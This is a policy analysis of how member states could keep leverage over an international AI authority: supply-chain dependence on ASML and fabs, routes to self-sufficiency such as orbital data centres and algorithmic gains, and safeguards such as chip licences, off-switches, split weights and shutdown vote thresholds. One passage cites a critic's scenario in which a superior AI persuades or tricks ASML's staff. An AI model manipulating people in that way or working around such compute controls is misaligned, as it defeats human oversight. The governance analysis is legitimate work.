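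Forethought also hopes that having several governments in control would reduce the risk of dictatorship, because the others could oppose a member that became authoritarian. This would work much better against some members than others. If Germany became authoritarian, the rest could outvote it and do without its data centres, though they would still want the mirrors it makes for ASML's machines. If the United States did, the others would have to oppose the authority's largest owner, which also hosts half the compute and supplies some of the technology in ASML's machines.

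Countries outside the project would have even less to bargain with. Forethought recommends giving them major benefits and credible reassurances that the project would respect their sovereignty, partly because frightened governments might steal the weights or cut corners on safety. China could pose a serious threat if it were frightened, but Kenya or Peru could not do so on its own because neither could train a rival model or interrupt the supply of chips. Their benefits would therefore depend on the members keeping their word.

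### Holding on to what stays scarce

Leicht advises countries without frontier AI to ask what will still be hard to get when AI labour is cheap. An AI system might design a new drug, but someone still has to run the trials and build the production plant. He thinks robots and advanced machinery will also still be hard to get. A factory that can quickly try out an AI system's designs and send back detailed measurements could be almost as hard to build as the AI itself. Lithography machines and memory would also become more valuable as demand for chips grew.

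He therefore argues that governments should screen foreign purchases of such companies. American investors may already understand what these factories will be worth, while their owners still judge them by today's profits. His example is Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's company, which is buying up manufacturers. He also wants factories to add sensors, make their production lines easier to change and train workers to act on an AI system's suggestions. Otherwise, American companies may find it easier to build new factories at home.

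A scarce product gives a country leverage only if the buyer can't get it from someone else. Germany, Japan and South Korea all make excellent industrial robots. If each had an advanced robot factory, they would be interchangeable suppliers, and the authority could deal with whichever offered the best terms. All three might become rich without gaining any influence over decisions about AI.

Screening foreign owners protects less than it seems. The Dutch government could take control of Nexperia away from Wingtech, but it could not make the plant in Dongguan ship chips. A country that wants to be able to withhold a supply needs the difficult production steps, and the people who know how to do them, on its own territory.

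Leicht himself raises the most serious objection, which is that the United States could cut off a country much more easily than that country could respond in kind. It could also retaliate through tariffs, intelligence sharing or defence. He thinks no clever AI policy would solve this and that such countries need more power in general. If the United States dominated an AI authority, a supplier of a scarce product might secure good contracts and continued access to the models, but it would need several other suppliers to refuse at the same time to block a decision that Washington cared about.

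## Whether the authority could supply itself

An authority that had to keep its suppliers happy would have an obvious reason to replace them. Self-sufficiency would mean that it could maintain and enlarge its capability without any state's consent to supply it. The steps towards that goal get harder in roughly this order:

| Step | What the authority would need | Rough time | What members would see |
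|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling chips | Money, and sellers with chips to spare | Months to two years | Orders on the chipmakers' books |
| Generating power | Power stations, with fuel or land | Two to ten years | Construction that shows up on satellite images |
| Automating research | The models it is building anyway | Perhaps by the early 2030s | Very little from outside the laboratories |
| Automating maintenance | Robots, or servers that need no repairs | Unknown | Robot orders and vanishing local jobs |
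| Building fabs | Imported machines, materials and experienced engineers | Four to five years | A huge building and orders to a few toolmakers |
| Building the machines for fabs | Mirrors, light sources and thousands of suppliers | Ten years or more without much help from AI | New factories, and job offers to ASML's engineers |
| Leaving national territory | Rockets or ships, and regular resupply | The 2030s at the earliest on a large scale | Launches and ships, which governments track |

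Spare chips, private power stations and automated staff would help the authority hold out longer after a cut-off, but it would need its own factories to keep growing without its suppliers.

### Spare chips and repairs

Replacing worn-out chips would be fairly cheap. If a 5-gigawatt fleet of 3.5 million H100s lost 10% of its chips a year, five years of spares would cost about $55 billion, roughly what the fleet could earn in half a year. Stockpiling for growth would cost far more. To grow to 2.6 times its size in a year, as the world's AI compute recently has, the fleet would need another 8 gigawatts' worth of chips, costing about $176 billion, and finished data centres to put them in.

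Stored chips also go out of date. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing speed a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a chip that spent two years in a warehouse would do about half as much work as a new one at the same price. The authority could not easily hide its stockpile either, since governments could compare its chip deliveries with its power use.

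From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran 864 servers without technicians in a sealed, nitrogen-filled container on the seabed off Orkney in Scotland. They failed about one eighth as often as similar servers on land. If the authority built sealed halls that did as well, 94% of its chips would still work after five years without repairs. AI chips run much hotter than those servers did, so more would probably fail. The power and cooling equipment would still need repairs, which robots would have to do instead of electricians and plumbers.

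### A fab of its own

The authority would need few processors by the chip industry's standards. A wafer yields perhaps 50 good chips of the H100's size, so replacing 350,000 chips a year would take about 600 wafers a month. Expanding the fleet 2.6-fold in a year would take about 10,000 a month. TSMC planned its first plant in Arizona for 20,000 wafers a month, so one plant of that size could supply a 5-gigawatt fleet with processors. Memory would need a separate plant, because the memory attached to each H100 takes up several times as much silicon as the processor.

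TSMC announced the Arizona plant in May 2020 and promised production in 2024. It later postponed this to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and brought in several hundred from Taiwan. Volume production began at the end of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement. TSMC is the world's most experienced chip manufacturer and had American subsidies and its usual suppliers, so an authority starting from nothing would probably take longer. The plant also depended on other countries. Its EUV machines come from the Netherlands, and TSMC at first had to send its advanced wafers to Taiwan for packaging.

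Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated in 2021 that making every major region self-sufficient in chips would take at least $1 trillion in extra investment worldwide and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. The American share of the investment was $350 billion to $420 billion. The association wanted subsidies for American fabs but not an end to global trade, so it had some reason to make complete self-sufficiency look wasteful. The estimate also predates the AI boom. Still, the American figure would be about three and a half years' revenue for a 5-gigawatt fleet, which a rich authority could raise, though it would also need engineers who know how to make the machines.

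### China's attempt to replace ASML

China has tried harder than anyone else to replace ASML. Its most advanced fabs have reached the 7-nanometre generation, using imported immersion DUV machines.

*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that a Chinese programme has started to produce immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use. *Конкурент ASML*, bin.ua's Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Information, puts planned output at 5 machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at local suppliers are holding back production. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the 5 machines with ASML's 130 a year. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would also stop ASML from servicing the immersion machines that five Chinese chipmakers already own, so China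 might need its own machines just to keep production at its current level.

China's EUV effort is much further behind. *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* (Jacobs) relays a Reuters report that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, finished a prototype in early 2025, built partly with second-hand ASML components. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In October 2026 the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to the Russian report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

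A week later the Chinese company Landau Flint showed a prototype EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), another Russian report, puts the output of one of the company's models at just over 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds. Staff at the fair expected series production in three to five years. The light source is one of the three main parts of an EUV machine, and the company still has to make it run reliably for long periods.

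The best public forecast, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, estimates when Chinese machines will make chips in large commercial quantities, since a machine that prints a few chips in a laboratory may still be many years from use in a fab. One method adds the time the world's industry needed to develop the technology to the year China started. The other finds the old ASML machine that most resembles China's latest and adds the years ASML needed to get from there to large commercial production.

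| Goal | Method | Years added | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre chips with Chinese immersion DUV machines | Start of China's effort (2002 or 2011) | 30 or 27 | 2032 to 2038 |
| | Comparable ASML machine | 8 to 11, from 2025 | 2033 to 2036 |
| 5-nanometre chips with Chinese EUV machines | Start of China's effort (2015 or 2021) | 23 | 2038 to 2044 |
| | Comparable ASML machine | 12 to 14, from 2025 | 2037 to 2039 |

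Since only ASML has ever brought EUV to market, this base rate rests on a single case. The starting years are also debatable, and choosing 2021 instead of 2015 moves the EUV date by six years. The AI Futures Project lists reasons China might be faster. China can skip ASML's dead ends, such as the early attempt to make light from xenon, and it can steal secrets or hire people who know them. The state does not need a quick profit, and AI could improve simulations and software. However, Chinese fabs have avoided inferior domestic machines, which deprives the toolmakers of practice. ASML also relies on 5,100 suppliers, and China has barely started on some materials, such as the light-sensitive films for EUV.

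Analysts at the bank UBS who studied patents put China roughly where ASML stood in 2004. According to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, they expect no viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade, but they expect high-volume production with Chinese immersion machines in two to five years. That is much earlier than the mid-2030s, though the UBS forecast may include chips less demanding than the 7-nanometre ones.

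Huawei is also trying to get more out of older machines by shortening the paths that signals travel inside a chip. It hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* compares today's best Chinese AI chips to what Nvidia sold about five years ago.

An authority that included the United States would start from a better position than China if the Dutch cut it off. American firms already make ASML's light sources, and the American company xLight is developing a new kind that uses a particle accelerator. But the authority would still lack Zeiss's EUV mirrors, because the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them works exclusively with ASML. China has advantages the authority would not have, including a large domestic market, universities that train engineers and a government that can order its fabs to try a bad machine.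 If China needs until the late 2030s, an authority without powerful AI would probably not finish much sooner.

### Outgrowing everybody else

Much more powerful AI could change these estimates. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the country leading in AI might eventually produce over 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the argument speculative and tentative.

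Output has roughly doubled every 30 years in recent history, and two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more workers, which produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant that sets the pace. The equation means that an economy's growth rate is always k times its current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

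Suppose country A starts with an output of 2 and country B with an output of 1. The equation makes A's output infinite at a time T = 1/(2k), which can't happen in reality, but the two economies draw far apart before then:

| Time | A's output | B's output | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| Half of T | 4 | 1.33 | 3 times |
| 90% of T | 20 | 1.82 | 11 times |
| 99% of T | 200 | 1.98 | 101 times |

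Davidson then considers how trade among other countries could prevent this. Countries that trade with each other grow like one large economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader would therefore need more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold in the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%.

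No country makes everything it needs, either. If the United States lost access to ASML, it would have to rediscover what the company knows before it could make more chips. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its economy doubled every year, it would soon recover. It could also threaten to end trade to get a better deal, or cut its ties gradually.

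Davidson worries most about the objection that others can copy the leader's technology. Companies in the leading country would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might direct German workers to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next ones in Germany. To prevent this, the government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson thinks a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort of that kind. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is most likely to make that effort, because it could extend its existing controls on chip exports.

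Davidson also asks whether partners in such a bloc would trust each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or credible promises could overcome this fear. That seems optimistic for an authority whose smaller founders already suspect that the United States might take it over.

### Ten times the output, then robots that build robots

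Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, estimated how quickly physical production could grow once AI can do all mental work. They expect factories to grow more slowly than AI capabilities at first, because millions of copies of a finished model can run almost at once, but factories need years to build millions of robots. Algorithms also improve faster than robots.

In their account, AI first directs human workers. It might advise them through cameras and earphones, plan whole factories and coordinate large projects. They estimate that better individual work would double output, better management would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it. Together these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round down to about 10.

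Robots would then replace the human workers and build more robots. The authors estimate how fast the number of robots could double in two ways:

- American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, enough to replace that capital in about two years. AI management might halve the time.
- A robot that works day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do work worth about $240,000 a year and might cost $100,000 to make. It would pay for itself in five months. New factories and the extra cost of hurrying would lengthen this to one or two years, and cheap AI labour would shorten it again.

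Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, compared with six years for the latest doubling of the world's robots. Growth is expected to double in speed after every one to five doublings, because the technology improves with experience. At the extreme, tiny machines might double in days or weeks, as fruit flies do.

Critics disagree about whether these figures are too high or too low. Some think AI much smarter than people could skip robots and go straight to microscopic machines. Others point out that robots need energy and metals, whose prices would soar if demand doubled every year. The averages may also hide which goods would be hardest for the authority to make itself. A car factory and a lithography plant both count as manufacturing capital, but a robot economy that could build everything except EUV mirrors would still have to import the advanced chips its robots need.

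The early stages would also depend on states, because the workers AI directs are citizens of some country and a factory full of robots needs land and mines.

### Whether ASML could hold out

A critic of Davidson's essay, who expects much faster growth, argued that a company with a six-month lead in AI could overcome even ASML. It could steal ASML's data, buy the company, or offer ASML's suppliers huge sums to switch sides and then build its own machines in less than six months. An AI far more intelligent than ASML's managers and staff might also persuade or trick them.

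Davidson replied that hacking would probably fail, because ASML keeps important data offline and some of its knowledge exists only in people's heads. Buying from ASML's suppliers would take many months, since ASML built up its factories from years of their output. He thought the AI company would do better by working with ASML than by trying to replace it, and that ASML could demand a large share of the profits. If the leading AI company offered too little, ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up.

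That last point holds only if there is a runner-up. Davidson accepted that if the leader could keep everyone else from developing equally good AI for years, for example through sabotage, ASML could no longer choose to wait. He called this the critic's strongest argument.

An AI authority might have this advantage from the start. If outsiders kept to MacAskill's training limit, ASML could not expect another buyer with comparable AI to appear in six months. But ASML would still have customers who make chips for phones and cars, so it could do without the authority's business for a long time. The authority could not easily buy off ASML's most important suppliers, because ASML owns the light-source maker Cymer and 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors.

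On balance, Davidson has the better argument if the authority's AI is only as good as the best human experts. He would probably be wrong about an AI that could design a lithography machine from published research and get it to work after a few attempts. Nobody knows how many attempts an AI would need, and each one would require mirrors that take months to make.

### An authority has no country

Davidson's argument concerns a country that already has an economy, land and an army. The authority would start with none of these. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan produce roughly 44% of world output, but their citizens and companies own the factories. The authority would own some data centres and perhaps hold some contracts.

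Davidson's case of a single company is therefore a closer comparison. In it, a company with a monopoly on the best AI buys $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world within nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson would bet against that, though he later thought it more plausible than he had at first. If the capital doubled once a year, the company would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world's capital did not grow.

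A government could stop the company long before then, and Davidson expects it to have strong reasons to do so. Several governments could similarly stop the authority, although the treaty would give it more legal protection. Each factory would be subject to a member's law, so building a complete supply chain inside the members' territory would only change which governments could stop the authority. If the authority built a fab in Japan to escape Taiwanese pressure, Japan could close the fab.

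If all production moved to the United States, the authority might no longer need Dutch machines or Korean memory, but the United States could then stop it at every step. The self-sufficiency would be American rather than the authority's own. This is also the most likely arrangement, because the United States could approve most of the spending alone. The smaller founders would see the plan several years before it worked, when the authority placed its first orders for a second source of lithography machines. They would have to object then, while the authority still needed their suppliers.

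### Data centres in orbit

The authority might try to avoid depending on any host country by moving its data centres into space, where solar panels could power them almost without interruption and they would need no national grid. Companies are already working on this. Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 chip in November 2025, and Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites for AI computing.

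SpaceX hopes for 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite. At that rate, satellites supplying one gigawatt of computing would weigh 10,000 tonnes, about 24 times as much as the International Space Station. SpaceX's Starship rocket could launch them in 100 flights if it carried 100 tonnes each time. If the satellites lasted five years, replacing them would take another 20 flights a year for each gigawatt. At about $1,500 a kilogram, a typical list price for a large rocket today, the first gigawatt would cost $15 billion to launch. Google's researchers thought the price might fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would reduce the cost to $2 billion.

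Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it in orbit, and governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. International organisations can partly avoid this, because a later convention lets them keep their own register if enough of their members have joined the treaties. An AI authority could do this, as the European Space Agency does, so that no single state had jurisdiction over its satellites, though its members would share legal responsibility for them.

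The authority would still depend on states if it put its chips on satellites. It would need launch sites, and a government can refuse a launch licence as easily as a grid connection. Only governments can file for radio frequencies at the International Telecommunication Union, so one would have to apply on the authority's behalf. The chips would still come from factories on Earth. A government could also attack the satellites. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed their own satellites in tests.

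An orbital fleet would at least protect the authority from a sudden power cut or a police raid, and satellites already in orbit could run for years without deliveries. Instead of depending on its hosts, the authority would depend on whoever controls the rockets, which at present is mostly one American company. Moving to orbit would therefore strengthen the United States against the other founders.

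Davidson considers the more distant possibility that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. He is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim 90% of the resources in space or only 60%. If an authority could build factories in space from materials found there, it would need no state's consent, but no one has built even a simple factory that way.

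### Ships and platforms

On the high seas, beyond any country's waters, a ship is subject to the state whose flag it flies. A ship without a flag has no state to protect it, and a foreign navy may board it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not rule out ships that fly the flag of the UN, its specialised agencies or the IAEA. An AI authority would have to become a UN agency to use this provision, which an American-led group of nine countries might not want. A platform in a coastal state's exclusive economic zone, which can reach 200 nautical miles from shore, would come under that state's jurisdiction.

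In 2000 a company called HavenCo set up servers on Sealand, an old wartime fort off the English coast whose owners claimed it was an independent country. HavenCo promised customers a place beyond the reach of governments, but it attracted few and went offline in 2008. It was tiny and badly run, so its failure does not prove that a data centre at sea is impossible. But a gigawatt platform would need far more than HavenCo did, including fuel or a reactor, spare parts and cables to shore, all of which would pass through some state's ports or waters. It would also be an easier target for a navy than a site in Texas.

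### Faster algorithms on the chips it has

The authority could also get more out of its existing chips by using better algorithms. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months since 2012, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. Over the four and a half years that TSMC needed in Arizona, progress at the central rate would let the same chips do work that once took about 100 times as many. Even the slowest rate in that range would give a factor of about 15. A better algorithm also needs no building permit or supplier, and the authority can use it as soon as it works.

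This would not protect the authority from a chip embargo if its rivals had the same algorithms, because they would benefit equally while also buying new chips. The authority would have to find better methods and keep them secret. In the earlier example of an embargo on the authority alone, everyone else together would have 2.6 times as much hardware as the authority after one year, and 9.4 times after two. To make up for that, its algorithms would have to be better by the same factor.

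| Length of embargo | Everyone else's hardware advantage | Lead the authority needs if algorithms improve 3 times a year | If they improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.6 times | 10 months | 5 months |
| Two years | 9.4 times | 24 months | 12 months |
| Three years | 29 times | 37 months | 18 months |

At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, the authority would have to keep almost every improvement secret from the start of the embargo, which seems unrealistic. Davidson notes that OpenAI made similar systems easier to build just by announcing its o1 model with a graph of how performance rose with computing time. If AI research sped up algorithmic progress to tenfold a year, a lead of about half the length of the embargo would be enough. The authority might manage that for a year or two, especially if AI did most of its research and few people knew the methods.

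MacAskill mentions a more extreme possibility. In the scenario, American leaders take an "intelligence explosion" seriously, and Forethought treats a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency within a year as possible. If only the authority had this gain, everyone else would need more than ten years of hardware growth at the current pace to catch up, and chip suppliers would have lost most of their leverage in a single year. But researchers test new algorithms by running experiments on chips, so a fixed stock of chips could slow such a gain.

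Members would find it very hard to notice progress of this kind, because the authority would place no unusual orders and its sites would use as much electricity as before. Supplier states might not realize for months that an embargo would no longer work, and would find out only if they had people inside the laboratories or if the authority released a much better model.

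## Keeping the dependence by design

If member states waited until their leverage was fading to ask for new terms, the authority's leaders might have little reason to agree. The states would do better to write the dependence into the founding treaty and build it into the chips while the authority still needed their cooperation. Planners in 1946 had a similar aim when they proposed spreading nuclear plants among rival countries.

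### Off-switches and divided weights

MacAskill's plan for Forethought already includes two safeguards against an American takeover, the off-switches and the divided weights. He does not say whether the leader of one founding country could use an off-switch alone, and his draft treaty mentions neither safeguard. The treaty's omission is serious because his list of major decisions does not include removing such a safeguard. Unless the treaty protected the switches, the United States could probably remove them with its own 52% of the vote.

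Nobody could unlock the encrypted weights unless two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed. Adi Shamir published a method for enforcing such a rule in 1979. In its simplest form, the secret key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person holds one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through any one point, so one person alone learns nothing about the key, but two people can combine their points to draw the line and find the key. For a six-of-nine rule, each founder would get one point on a curve that takes six points to determine (a polynomial of degree five). Five founders who pooled their points would still know nothing about the key.

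This rule would give the smaller founders far more power than their equity does. The United States and its four Five Eyes partners would need one more founder to unlock a model. The Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Japan could keep it locked by acting together, although they would hold only about 7.5% of the votes between them.

But once six founders had unlocked a model for use, the data centre's host could copy it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way to train and run a model without ever putting all of it in one place. Each participant holds one part, does its share of the calculation and passes the result on. The motive is commercial, since participants can charge for access only if nobody can leave with a complete copy.

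The method assumes that no participant or group of attackers has more than a small part of the computing power the model requires. The United States would violate that assumption if it hosted half of the authority's compute. Spreading the parts around the world would also make the model slow. Light takes about 0.2 seconds to travel 40,000 kilometres through glass fibre, and the signal might have to make that trip for each piece of a word the model produces. Each user would then get about five pieces a second, which would be fast enough for work that can wait but too slow for most paying customers.

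### A treaty that runs out

Members would have to replace MacAskill's interim treaty at most five years after AGI, which would give them another chance to bargain. Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964 gave the American company Comsat 61% of the investment. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped each member's votes at 40%. The other countries owned the ground stations and telephone networks that the satellites needed, which probably helped them get this concession.

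The members of an AI authority might be in a weaker position when the deadline came, because five years after AGI the authority might need few of their researchers and none of their money. MacAskill does not specify what would happen if the members failed to agree. If the interim terms continued, the United States would have little reason to accept a smaller share. The deadline would give the other members leverage only if the authority's permission to operate ended with the treaty and they could enforce this.

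### A minority that can stop the machines

A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) relies much more heavily on such means. The organisation would concentrate most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure facilities and supervise the most advanced AI development there. At first it would have a strong executive, modelled on that of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries pooled control of those industries in the 1950s. States would have several ways to restrain it:

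- A minority of members could switch off its compute remotely. The proposal gives 30% as an illustration and allows for a higher figure, possibly even above half.
- A large enough minority could also impose a pause in AI development against the organisation's wishes.
- The organisation could use advanced AI itself only for a few purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences against its dangers, and members would oversee this use.
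- Its facilities would stand far from cities, so that a state could destroy one as a last resort without killing many civilians.

The limits on the organisation's own use of AI have a weak point. The organisation could automate its research and improve its algorithms to develop safer AI, and these two changes would probably erode states' leverage soonest.

Remote siting would help only states that have long-range missiles and are willing to use them, such as France and perhaps the United Kingdom, but not New Zealand. A data centre in the Nevada desert would still be on American soil, and attacking it could start a war between nuclear powers. The off-switch is the more useful idea because it would give small states the same power as large ones.

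The 30% threshold would have to count members, not shares. In MacAskill's plan, the eight smaller founders together hold 15% of the equity, so they could not reach 30% of the shares even if they all agreed. If the threshold counted members, three of the nine founders would be enough.

### Chips that need a new licence

A remote off-switch is difficult to build, because nobody can reliably send a signal to a chip that its owner has disconnected from the internet. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gets round this by designing chips that stop unless somebody keeps approving them. He would put thousands of small "security blocks" on each chip, and each block would work as follows:

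1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes on to whoever issues licences.
2. The issuer uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing some small task that the chip can't work without.

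The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes similar licences as one use of a trusted device added to AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that each licence cover a fixed amount of computing, so that a very large training run would need fresh permission partway through. Governments or international bodies could then use renewal as a "pause button" for chips they no longer physically control.

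Members could choose how long an AI authority could hold out against them by setting the length of its licences. If licences lasted seven days, members could stop the authority within a week by declining to renew them, whereas a chip embargo would take months to hurt. Members would not need access to the site, so this would work even after a host had seized it. If the United States seized the machines it hosts, for example, it would need two to three weeks to train a model at the 10²⁷ FLOP limit, and a seven-day licence would run out first. Short licences would be less useful against a host that also took a finished model, because it could do a lot of harm with the model in a week.

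Members would also have to trust that nobody had made chips that ignored the licence. The chips would probably come from an American designer and a Taiwanese fab, and both countries would have an interest in the outcome. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that inspectors from several countries watch production and test a random sample. If they tested one device in 1,000 and somebody had slipped in *n* faulty ones, they would find at least one with a probability of

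1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of detection is 63% for 1,000 faulty devices and more than 99.99% for 10,000. A government that wanted enough of them to train a frontier model would therefore almost certainly get caught, if the tests could recognise a faulty device.

### Limits on what the authority may own

Licences control chips that the authority already has. Members could also try to stop it from replacing its suppliers, which it could do in several ways given enough time and money. Neither MacAskill's plan nor the IOCCR proposal would forbid the authority to own fabs or power stations. The case for such a ban is that the authority would then need longer to replace its suppliers than it could hold out without them.

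A ban on fabs would be fairly easy to check, since a fab is hard to hide. But the authority could pay an American company to build one, so the ban would also have to cover loans and exclusive contracts. Even then, the United States could build a complete supply chain of its own, which would leave the other members no better off. Aarne and Petrie mention a remedy that would bind states as well as the authority, in which governments would spread the chip supply chain across countries so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. No single state can do so today, so members would only have to preserve the present situation, although the United States and China are both spending heavily to change it.

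Banning the authority from having its own power stations would achieve less. The host could seize a power station along with the data centre, and other members would gain little from the ban because they could not cut off the grid supply anyway. The ban might also delay the authority by years if it had to wait for a grid connection.

Members could also limit stockpiles, as the planners of 1946 wanted to do with nuclear material. Aarne and Petrie propose that states register and manage stocks of AI chips that lack built-in controls, because a large hidden stock would let its owner ignore the rules. A treaty could extend this to the authority's spare chips. If it allowed six months of replacements, a 5-gigawatt fleet that lost 10% of its 3.5 million H100s a year could keep about 175,000 in reserve. That would be plenty for repairs, but growing 2.6-fold during a one-year embargo would take 5.6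 million more chips. The limit would have to include chips in half-used data centres, or the authority could install its reserve early to get around it.

A cap like this would leave the authority exposed to an earthquake or a war in Taiwan as well as to its members' threats. It also would not limit gains from better algorithms. Licences would still work if algorithms improved, because they stop a chip whatever program it is running.

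### How many votes should stop the authority

A low threshold for shutting down the authority makes it easier for a state to stop it in order to extract money or favours, while a high threshold makes it more likely that members will fail to stop it when they should.

Suppose the authority has ten equal members. If three votes are enough to stop it, it needs eight signatures to renew its licences. To measure abuse, assume that each member has a 5% chance each year of wanting a shutdown for selfish reasons. To measure paralysis, assume that a real danger has arisen and that each member independently has a 40% chance of voting to stop, or 70% if the danger is more obvious. These probabilities are invented.

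| Votes needed to stop | Signatures needed to continue | Chance of an abusive shutdown in a year | Chance of failing to stop a real danger (40% vote to stop) | The same, if 70% vote to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40% | 0.6% | Under 0.001% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 5 | About 1 in 360,000 | 83% | 15% |

If one vote could trigger a shutdown, an abusive one would be likely within two years. If each lasted a month, it would cost a 5-gigawatt authority about $10 billion, which averages to $4 billion a year given how often they would happen. Requiring three votes would cut that average to just over $100 million, and the members would still act in most emergencies. Requiring six would nearly eliminate abuse, but the members would usually fail to act unless the danger was obvious. On these assumptions, a threshold close to the IOCCR's 30% therefore looks like a sensible compromise.

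The assumption that members decide independently is the weakest one. If seven of the ten depended on the United States for their defence and would not vote against it, the other three would all have to vote for a shutdown. If each had a 40% chance of doing so, the vote would fail 94% of the time. Voting in blocs also makes abuse easier, because a country that could always bring two others along could in effect force a shutdown alone. The same threshold could therefore block a needed shutdown or allow an abusive one, depending on who the members are.

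Aarne and Petrie consider a related problem, in which chips enforce rules signed by governments. All the main governments would have to sign any new set of rules, which would last about three months. If they could not agree on the next set, a majority could extend the current one, so no single government could block an extension to win concessions. The fraction of signatories needed for an extension matters a great deal when there are few of them. With three blocs and a majority rule, any two could refuse to extend the rules until the third gave them what they wanted. If one signature were enough, a government could secretly extend old, looser rules for its own data centres after agreeing to stricter ones.

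They also consider accepting the veto. AI development could affect everyone alive, so it might be reasonable to require every major government's consent. A group that could halt the system might also use its position to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered only the chips used for research. Hospitals and banks could then keep using finished models, and a government that blocked research could not threaten them. Aarne and Petrie suggest a baseline of computing that the chips would always allow, such as small clusters or models that have passed a safety check. They think this would be very hard to build into early versions.

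The IOCCR proposal suggests another compromise. It would let a small share of members approve light penalties, such as restricting access to the best models, but require broader agreement for severe ones. Members could apply the same principle to the length of a shutdown. One vote might stop the authority for three days, three votes for a month, and six for as long as the six wished. If each of ten members could use its three days once a year, single-member shutdowns would last at most 30 days a year in total and cost about $10 billion. That is expensive, but the three days would give a government that had discovered something alarming time to persuade others.

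### How ready the technology is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 technical mechanisms on a four-point scale, and the ones these designs rely on are near the bottom.

| Mechanism | Rating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at data centres | Deployable now | Enough inspectors to watch every site continuously |
| Remote checks using security features in today's chips | Near-term | Protection against an owner who attacks the chip itself |
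| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development | A working prototype |
| Remote disablement | Needs research and development, and politically speculative | Governments willing to accept it |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | A prototype, and a rule for signatories who don't respond |

The study cites an estimate that chips with off-switches would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, and it puts the total at six to eight years or more. If work began in 2027, most AI chips would not have off-switches until about 2033 to 2035. By then, members may have lost most of their hold over research staff. The study also estimates that chipmaking may remain concentrated enough for governments to impose such designs only until some time between 2032 and 2036.

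These ratings come from a single author's reading of published work, so a chipmaker or an intelligence agency may be further ahead. The estimate that the chips would take four years to spread may also be too pessimistic. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, every new chip had an off-switch and 10% of the old ones failed each year, chips without an off-switch would make up 35% of the total after a year, 12% after two and 4% after three. Getting a design that rival governments trust is probably harder.

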